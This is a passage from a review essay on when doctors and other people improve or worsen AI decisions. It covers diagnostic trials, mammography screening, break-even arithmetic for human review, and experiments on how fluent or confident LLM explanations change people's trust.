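| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
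| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

In the earlier trial, doctors closed about a ninth of the gap between their own score and the AI's. In the later trial, they closed more than half when they answered first and about four-fifths when the AI answered first. The AI was no better than before, so the new arrangement probably explains most of the change, although the two trials involved different doctors. Doctors who answered first also looked at each case twice, which might have raised their scores a little even without AI.

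AI alone still had the highest score, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two workflows, so they could easily have missed a true gap of two to five points between assisted doctors and AI alone. The trial shows that the large loss in the 2024 study was avoidable, but it provides no evidence that doctors improved on the AI.

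For doctors who gave their own answer first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12 (8% of cases). The doctors were therefore mostly right to change their minds.

The trial also showed one way a doctor can make an AI less useful without distrusting it. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI went first. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on what the doctor had typed. If so, asking doctors to answer first protects their judgement from the AI but may reduce the AI's value as a second opinion, unless the software hides their answer from it.

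### Whether people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion has a solid experimental basis. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave the same advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result, which supports the JAMA paper's claim about experts.

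Aversion reportedly appears in about 75% of studies on the subject, but that count doesn't measure how often people reject good advice or how much accuracy they lose by doing so. The 2015 and 2019 experiments used numerical forecasts without explanations. In Shaw and Nave's study, the chatbot explained its advice, and participants almost always followed it when it was right. Lay people seem to have little aversion to fluent advice on puzzles, but judging aversion among doctors requires separate evidence.

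The most direct evidence comes from 461 real visits to a virtual urgent-care service, which Emanuel and Baker-Butler describe in a reply to their critics that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. In each visit, an AI questioned the patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient and made the final decision. Expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'.

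This study comes closer than any vignette to showing that doctors spoil good advice in practice, but it has serious limits. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that it covered simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and that the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. A service that ran on this AI alone would have had to send those patients to someone. The doctors also had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, so a different decision was not necessarily a rejection of its advice.

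Doctors may ignore AI simply because they are busy. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of an LLM-based system in a hospital emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30%. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. Yesil blames fatigue, which could explain a decline within a shift but not one over several weeks. The doctors used the system more for radiology consultations, so they seem to have been choosing when it was worth the effort. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both the unit with the AI and the unit without it.

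In Everett and colleagues' trial, 91% of the doctors said beforehand that they were open to using AI for complex reasoning, and 99% said so afterwards. Doctors who volunteer for a study of AI are probably keener on it than their colleagues, but the trial's results suggest that the design of the tool matters at least as much as attitudes do.

### Breast screening

The strongest real-world evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice in Europe. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms,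 and two read those with the highest scores.

In a screening trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

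The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software's results or made them worse. It therefore neither supports nor refutes the rule proposed in the JAMA paper, which exempts radiology anyway. It does refute any general claim that review by a person with AI is worse than the care patients already get. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) calls reading medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, and bases this on randomised trials.

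The Swedish arrangement also differs from a doctor checking a chatbot's diagnosis. The software determined how much human attention each scan received, and the radiologists decided whom to call back. This kind of division of labour was associated with better results in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Because the software gave scores and marks without a written argument, the trial does not show how radiologists would respond to fluent prose.

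### The replies

The AMA responded within days. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, AMA chief executive John Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room, and argues that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that leaves doctors responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals.

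Whyte's question is about what patients want, and many would refuse. But they might change their minds if they learned that the LLM missed fewer heart attacks and blood clots. The AMA also has an interest here because it represents doctors, whose work is at stake. The point about tasks is better, because an AI could do better in all five of the essay's comparisons and still leave a patient with a treatment she cannot afford or will not take.

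Wachter accepts more of the essay than the AMA does. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may get in the way when they intervene. He also expects AI to learn to extract the important facts from a messy case. But he objects that the authors neglect the other things doctors do, using the example of a hotel doorman. A manager who thinks the doorman's job is to open the door will replace him with an automatic door, and only later notice that he also hailed taxis, recognised guests and kept out intruders.

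Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman kills nobody, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They compare doctors who use AI to drivers with automatic safety features, who by their account still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. The reply is partly fair, because comfort and familiarity are weak reasons to keep a doctor's corrections if those corrections kill patients. But the driving figure comes from comparing cars on the road, and medicine has no equivalent comparison yet. The misdiagnosis figure shows that doctors make mistakes, but it doesn't show that AI alone would do better with the same patients.

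The two sides also disagree about whether AI can get the facts from a patient. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which lay people described a case to a chatbot and got much worse diagnoses than the chatbot produced from a written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were passing on someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could become merely a bad one. This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to their counter-evidence, the AMIE study, in which actors described symptoms they did not have. The urgent-care visits are better evidence because those patients described their own complaints, although these were mostly simple.

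A comment published with Prasad's article takes this further. In a vignette, one doctor has already collected the relevant facts and removed the mistakes, so the doctor reviewing the AI's answer has nothing to add. Real records contain errors, and the commenter describes one that listed a patient as pregnant and also due for prostate-cancer screening. If correcting such errors is a large part of what doctors contribute, trials with vignettes will make human review look less useful than it is. The objection applies to Everett and colleagues' results as much as to the essay.

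In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji suggests that research on AI could repeat a mistake made in past efforts to improve healthcare quality. Hospitals have often adopted measures that were easy to count, such as whether staff followed a guideline, and then found that patients fared no better. He gives the example of a trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an LLM-based support system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed.

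The Kenyan result is a good reason not to treat better notes as better care. It is weaker evidence against the JAMA essay, because clinicians in the trial still made the decisions. Emanuel and his co-authors could argue that the AI's advice was sound but people failed to make good use of it. The trial cannot rule out that explanation, because no patients received care from the AI alone.

One objection to trusting AI more would hold even if AI were always right. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who both worked on the 2024 GPT-4 trial. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a human must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and take responsibility for the outcome. Experiments on accuracy cannot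 refute this argument, because it is about responsibility. The argument also does not show that doctors should be free to overrule an AI's diagnosis.

On the evidence so far, the JAMA paper shows that a doctor's review does not automatically make a strong AI safer and can make it less accurate. This loss of accuracy may be avoidable, since it mostly disappeared in Goh and colleagues' trial when the workflow changed. The paper's critics have shown that high scores on prepared cases are poor evidence of how well an AI would perform in actual care, but they have little evidence that doctors' corrections help patients when the AI is better at diagnosis than the doctor.

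Both sides call for much the same study, which would assign real patients to doctors, doctors with AI, or AI alone, and record how the patients fared. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding back such research. He also conceded that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose people now, so researchers would have to measure that too.

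## The view that trust should match the task

Experiments support both critics of over-trust and critics of under-trust, partly because the two groups study different tasks. Some researchers conclude that people should decide how far to rely on AI for each kind of task, rather than being suspicious of it or deferring to it in general. A hospital, for example, might let software clear routine scans alone but keep it out of decisions about surgery.

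Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026), in the journal NEJM AI, offer a framework for making that choice in medicine. It has two dimensions: whether people or AI are more accurate at the task, and how far their errors differ. If a doctor and an AI miss the same blood clots, neither gains from consulting the other. If they miss different ones, each can catch some of the other's mistakes. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises an editorial in which Rodman and Zwaan give an example of such a difference: an AI may know how common each disease is in the population, while the clinician knows the local setting. (They also object that vignettes written to lure a doctor into an error don't show how often it happens in practice.)

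### The four zones

The framework sorts tasks into four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. The examples below come from other work.

By Parsons and Rodman's argument, as UVA Research News describes it, a choice of treatment is human-dominant when it depends on the patient's circumstances and the risks she will accept. Adding AI advice to such a task can do harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as new evidence even when it repeats what she already knows. In this model, she makes worse decisions with the advice than without it when the AI is weak and its advice overlaps heavily with her own knowledge.

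The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Radiology Today that in screening, AI might work best without human oversight on scans that are almost certainly normal, but he would still have radiologists judge what it flags in detection and triage. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that when an AI is more accurate than its users, they could always follow its advice, which leaves only legal or ethical reasons for involving a person.

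In hybrid review, people and AI share the work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a scheme in which AI reads the mammograms it can classify with high confidence and radiologists read the rest. The scheme cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many women were recalled or how many cancers were found. But the radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms that were difficult for the AI, so the reduction came more from the AI taking easy cases than from complementary skills. In law, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on an AI assistant for people reviewing default judgments, which are rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy on the legal requirements by 6.0% and cut their time by over a quarter.

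Disagreement resolution treats a conflict between a person's answer and an AI's as a reason to look again. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which the person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 recorded judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, with an overall gain of about 4.5 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The AI advice in these comparisons consisted of labels and probabilities, so the results may not apply to written arguments.

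Trust may need to vary from case to case within a task. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar therefore proposes letting AI read the cases it is confident about, and showing its advice on the others only when the clinician is unsure. The purpose of the work can matter too. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a trauma centre might let AI read X-rays first overnight but have doctors go first when they are teaching trainees.

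### When review helps

Whether a reviewer improves on an AI depends on three numbers. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and q the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the right answers are those the AI got right and the reviewer left alone, plus those the AI got wrong and the reviewer corrected:

accuracy with review = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)c

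Without review, accuracy is a. Review therefore helps only if

(1 − a)c > aq

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer makes a right answer wrong. Changing one wrong answer into another affects neither side. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for methods that overrule a majority vote.

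Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors, so c = 0.5. The table shows how many right answers the reviewer can make wrong before review stops helping.

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers from the AI per 1,000 cases | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 950 | 2.6% |
| 98% | 10 | 980 | 1.0% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrules one right answer in 50 clearly helps when the AI is 90% accurate. When the AI is 98% accurate, the same reviewer corrects 10 errors in 1,000 cases but wrongly overrules about 20 right answers. User A in the earlier worked example corrected 4 of 15 errors and wrongly overruled 5 of 85 right answers, a q of 5.9%, which is above the break-even rate of 4.7%.

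This is the sound part of the JAMA essay's argument that doctors will eventually worsen AI's performance. But under the same rule, some reviewers can still improve on a very accurate AI. Someone who intervenes only when she sees, say, that the chatbot has read the wrong patient's record may correct just 5% of its errors and still help, because she almost never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

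In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a more general version. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person changes an answer only when they disagree with the AI, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the AI is usually wrong when the person overrules it. They then examined seven datasets in which clinicians diagnosed cases before and after seeing AI advice. The pair beat both the clinicians and the AI in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who made at least as many answers wrong as right by overruling it. In two of the three datasets where the pair did best, the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice. The third had the largest gain, about 9%, but involved only seven orthopaedists and 12 X-rays.

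Berger and colleagues' averages give rough estimates of c and q. The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people took its advice in 34% of those cases. In 13%, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, and people kept their answer in 80% of those cases. The figures below assume that people never changed an answer the AI agreed with.

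| Arrangement | Right when the AI is wrong (c) | Wrong when the AI is right (q) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 27% | 69% |
| Person with AI advice | 45% | 18% | 74% |
| Second person breaks ties | 27% | 8% | 77% |
| AI alone | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Advised people caught almost half of the AI's errors, but to match the accuracy of the AI alone, they would have had to change no more than about 13% of its right answers to wrong ones. The tie-break caught far fewer errors but was more accurate than advised people because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. On average, it only matched the AI alone, although the results varied between datasets.

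### How AI advice changes the reviewer

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows why we could get a misleading estimate of c by testing people without AI and counting how often they are right where the AI is wrong. The study used 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. Panels of three people got 62.5% right and an AI got 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only the AI was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew whether to pick the panel's answer or the AI's would have scored 78.0%.

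When the panels had help from an AI, they did better on the questions it tended to get right but worse on those it got wrong. When the AI offered three possible answers with reasons, panels correctly answered 20.6% of the questions it had got wrong, down from 36.7% without help. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause, but the drop is what one would expect if people adopt the AI's mistakes. Reviewers are useful because their errors differ from the AI's, and showing them its answer may therefore remove some of that difference.

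The researchers also tried to choose automatically between the separate human and AI answers, mostly by confidence. Even the best methods did slightly worse on average than the better of the two sources alone, so the researchers found no reliable way to get the potential gain. Gains should also become harder to find as systems improve. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calculates that the more accurate the human and the AI both are, the less their errors can overlap before combining their answers stops helping.

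### Weighting errors by harm

The break-even rule counts every error equally, which is wrong for most medical decisions. Suppose 1,000 patients have chest pain, and an AI gives the right advice for 980 of them but misses a clot in the other 20. A reviewer finds 10 of the missed clots but also orders needless scans for 29 patients whom the AI had correctly cleared. Accuracy falls from 98% to 96.1%. Most patients would still want the review, because 10 missed clots would do much more harm than 29 needless scans.

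To include this in the rule, let h be the harm of an error the reviewer corrects divided by the harm of an error the reviewer introduces. Review then reduces harm if

h(1 − a)c > aq

In the example, review is worthwhile if a missed clot is more than about three times as bad as a needless scan. If a missed clot is ten times as bad, the reviewer could wrongly change up to 10% of the AI's right answers before doing more harm than good.

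The weighting favours review only if the reviewer catches the dangerous errors. A doctor who corrects half of an AI's mistakes, but only trivial ones, has the same c as the doctor in the example and prevents almost no harm. The weighting can also count against review, as when a doctor dismisses an AI's correct warning of a clot and so replaces a correct answer with a dangerous error.

Review also takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the minutes spent checking AI drafts with the minutes lost when an error gets through. In one example, a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while a missed error loses ten hours. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, so even a 98% accurate AI is worth checking.

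### Whether anyone knows the numbers

The doctor with the chest-pain patient does not know a, c or q. A published accuracy figure is an average over other people's cases, and her patient may be unusual. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a study of 272 people in which stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Showing the system's record on similar past cases did improve them, but few chatbots have such a record.

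People can learn roughly how reliable a system is if they get quick feedback, which doctors and managers often lack. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with AI partners, which they could mute if they kept giving wrong answers. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and got 79% of the greatest possible gain. Judging individual answers was harder. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost no guide to which answer was right.

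An organisation could get the numbers by auditing its own cases, but this is slow. By Lijo's calculation, it would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain one. A clinic that audited five a day would need 14 working weeks, and its supplier might replace the model in that time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how fast accuracy can change. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models had overtaken the experts. A task that a hospital had placed in the human-dominant zone could have moved out of it before the hospital finished writing its policy.

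A new model can also change c and q. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) cites three experiments, with a total of 3,502 participants, in which people relied more on AI as its accuracy rose. Relying more on AI should lead people to spoil fewer right answers but also to catch fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. The table's assumption that c stays at 0.5 may therefore be too high for people reviewing very accurate systems. If c fell to 0.2 at 98% accuracy, the break-even q would be 0.4% instead of 1%.

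Lijo suggests erring towards suspicion when an AI's error rate is uncertain. In his example, underestimating the rate tenfold wastes up to 33.5 minutes a task, while overestimating it tenfold wastes 7. But he assumes that checkers never change a right answer to a wrong one. That is reasonable when they can look up a figure in a company's accounts, but much less so when they are checking a diagnosis. For tasks where people often overrule good advice, extra suspicion could do more harm than he allows for.

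### Decisions with no agreed right answer

These calculations require someone to judge which answers were right. For many decisions in teaching and management, competent people would not agree on that. A teacher may ask a chatbot whether a struggling pupil should repeat a year, or a manager may ask which of two good employees to promote. Later results do little to settle the question, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

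One response is to use expert judges as the standard, but these judges disagree with each other. Margondai and colleagues note that agreement among graders was limited in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work from 44 occupations.

Disagreement of this kind can change whether a reviewer appears to improve decisions or make them worse. For example, two head teachers might each judge whether 100 pupils need extra support and disagree about 20 of them. A teacher then reviews an AI's recommendations for these pupils and overrules 10, all among the disputed cases. By one head's standard, the teacher corrected seven decisions and made three wrong, raising accuracy by four percentage points. The other head would count three corrections and seven new errors, a fall of four points, and auditing more cases would not settle which head was right.

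The break-even rule can still apply to the parts of such decisions that someone can check, such as whether the chatbot has the pupil's attendance record right or whether a promotion policy contains the clause it quotes. It doesn't apply to whether the pupil would be happier staying with her friends, because nobody can check that against a definite answer. A school matching trust to the task could rely on AI for the facts once it had measured the AI's errors, but it would need a reason other than accuracy to decide who makes the final choice.

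## Whether fluent wording raises trust by itself

The chatbot's reply about the woman with chest pain could have persuaded her doctor because it was easy to read, because it sounded confident, or because it gave reasons, such as her age and the tenderness of her chest. In everyday use, "fluency" covers the first two, but all three can vary independently. A polished reply can say "I am not sure", for example. Most experiments change two or three of these features at once, so an apparent effect of smooth prose may be due to the confidence or the reasons.

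### Why easy text seems true

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take in information, and people seem to treat that ease as a clue to truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true slightly more often, although the colour was irrelevant to their accuracy. A year later, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh found that people rated unfamiliar sayings as more accurate when they rhymed. The difference disappeared when the researchers asked people to separate the wording from the claim.

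One explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and statements people have met before are more often true than false, so ease is usually a reasonable clue to truth. It is a poor clue with LLMs, which write false sentences as smoothly as true ones. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls judging their answers by polish a "fluency heuristic". But the early experiments used single statements about which people knew almost nothing. A doctor judging a diagnosis has much more information, so smooth wording could affect her far less.

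### The same advice in different words

A direct test would give people the same advice, including a mistake, vary only how polished the wording is, and count how many people notice the mistake. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026), presented at the information-systems conference AMCIS, describes such an experiment for experts. The AI's analysis stays constant, including a planted logical error, while the eloquence of its presentation varies. The researchers expect eloquence to make experts less vigilant, but their abstract gives only a design and expected contributions, with no results.

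*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognised fewer errors in chatbot answers as the answers became more fluent and plausible. But the answers came from different chatbots and types of prompt, so the more fluent ones may also have contained subtler errors.

The best-controlled comparison of wording used financial advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote advice for eight personal-finance scenarios in three styles: the neutral, analytical tone of an AI assistant, the structured manner of a financial planner, and the chatty style of an online forum. For each scenario, all three versions had the same facts, figures, reasoning and recommendation. The researchers asked 285 US adults to rate the advice.

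People preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten measures. They trusted the planner's style more by 0.24 standard deviations and were more willing to rely on it by 0.23. They still preferred it on eight measures when the source of the advice was not labelled. Wording can therefore change trust modestly even when the substance stays the same.

Ease of reading does not seem to have been the main reason. The forum style was the easiest to read, yet people trusted it no more than the AI style and thought its source less knowledgeable. The planner's style probably benefited from sounding knowledgeable. Kapadia and colleagues cannot say which feature mattered, because the styles differed in tone, structure and framing all at once. Their participants also rated the advice without acting on it or having to find errors.

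### Stated confidence and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied how sure an LLM sounded and how much it wrote. They showed 301 people questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and chose questions that the models often got wrong.

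With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they put more confidence in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations.

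In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", each at three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and the stated confidence. People's confidence closely followed the stated confidence and also rose with length. The data were about 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones as if length made no difference. But the extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% on this with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest versions.

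The content varied slightly between versions because the models wrote a new explanation for each one. One question concerned two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the carts end up with the same velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it added that they might be moving in different directions. Hedged explanations could therefore seem weaker because their reasoning was worse. Only the shortest versions were identical apart from the hedge, and the main tests combined all three lengths.

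Even so, people responded sensibly to stated confidence. Relying on it misleads them because models tend to sound too sure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports this overconfidence in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

One proposed safeguard is to match the wording to the model's internal confidence. In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, this made people better at spotting doubtful answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, probably because few of them knew the subject. When participants rejected a model's answer, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

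### Lay people, doctors and skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors followed AI advice more when it came with a prose explanation. It is the largest experiment on explanations in medicine, and Nature Medicine published it on 4 August 2026 under a different title.

The lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Each person received one of four forms of support:

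- the AI's prediction with a confidence score
- a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by an LLM, GPT-4V

AI support of any kind raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each form, in percentage points.

| Support | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
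| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM's explanations helped most when the AI was right and did most damage when it was wrong. They seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging it. Whether that is good depends on the AI's accuracy. If p is the share of photographs the AI gets right, the LLM explanation beats the bare prediction when

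13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) > 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

which gives p > 0.58. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so its fluent explanations did more good than harm on average. (This counts every error equally and assumes that people would respond in the same way to a more or less accurate AI.)

The explanations differed from the heat maps in content as well as form, so the experiment does not isolate fluency. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone. When the AI was wrong, they estimate the difference between an LLM explanation and a bare prediction at 4.8 points after statistical adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3.

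One result does suggest that readable prose influences people beyond its content. Dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people still did 11.7 points better with an LLM explanation than with a heat map, and 9.2 points better than with similar images. A poor explanation gives little reason to believe a prediction, so the prose itself apparently persuaded them. When the AI was wrong, the LLM applied real criteria to ambiguous features and seldom invented a symptom. For example, it described the two halves of a harmless mole as not matching.

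The doctors had a much harder task. They typed their own diagnoses for 12 images that could show any of dozens of skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained least from the LLM explanations and most from the prediction alone, although the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy with any form of support.

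That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because doctors who were right 11.5% of the time could not have lost 21 points. The lay people had only two options and started near 70%, so their accuracy had much more room to fall. To compare people on the same task, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' images to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu said that experts can check an explanation against what they know. For a less experienced reader, he said, it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

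The comparison with students supports this account, but the researchers classed participants as "deferential" if those participants were right only on cases where the AI was right. Someone who rejected the AI's wrong prediction and then chose a different wrong diagnosis would therefore count as deferential. The task was hard, so this must have happened often. Part of the gap between students and doctors may reflect how much dermatology they knew rather than how readily they followed the AI.

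The doctors' resistance also depended on whether they saw the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own answer. Half of the participants saw it before. Among doctors given LLM explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

### Explanations that readers can check

Radiologists gained most from the type of explanation that primary care doctors found least useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI, while others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards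 one diagnosis.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI. The bare diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about as often with the bare diagnosis. They followed the first item on the list 63% to 80% of the time. The list and the reasoning were both around 200 words long, so length alone cannot explain why people follow bad advice.

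However, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version may have done better partly because the advice was more accurate. One check that allowed for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Another, restricted to cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, found no significant benefit. The figures for wrong advice are also based on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases sometimes differed between formats.

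The two medical experiments may disagree because their explanations gave doctors different things to check. A radiologist could compare each step of the explanation with the case description and the scan. In the skin study, the doctor had only a photograph, and GPT-4V wrote the explanation to justify a prediction another AI had already made. This is a guess, since the studies also differed in specialty, task and the doctors' skill.

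A written reason does not always increase reliance on AI advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, then showed each person either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation, with or without a paragraph explaining it. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. Adding the paragraph did not detectably change that figure. The paragraph was short and general, and people may have had clear views about how much risk they wanted with their pension.

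In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested readers who could not check the answer. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, each with an AI answer, and paid them for correctly judging whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted the answers with different kinds of explanation.

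| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

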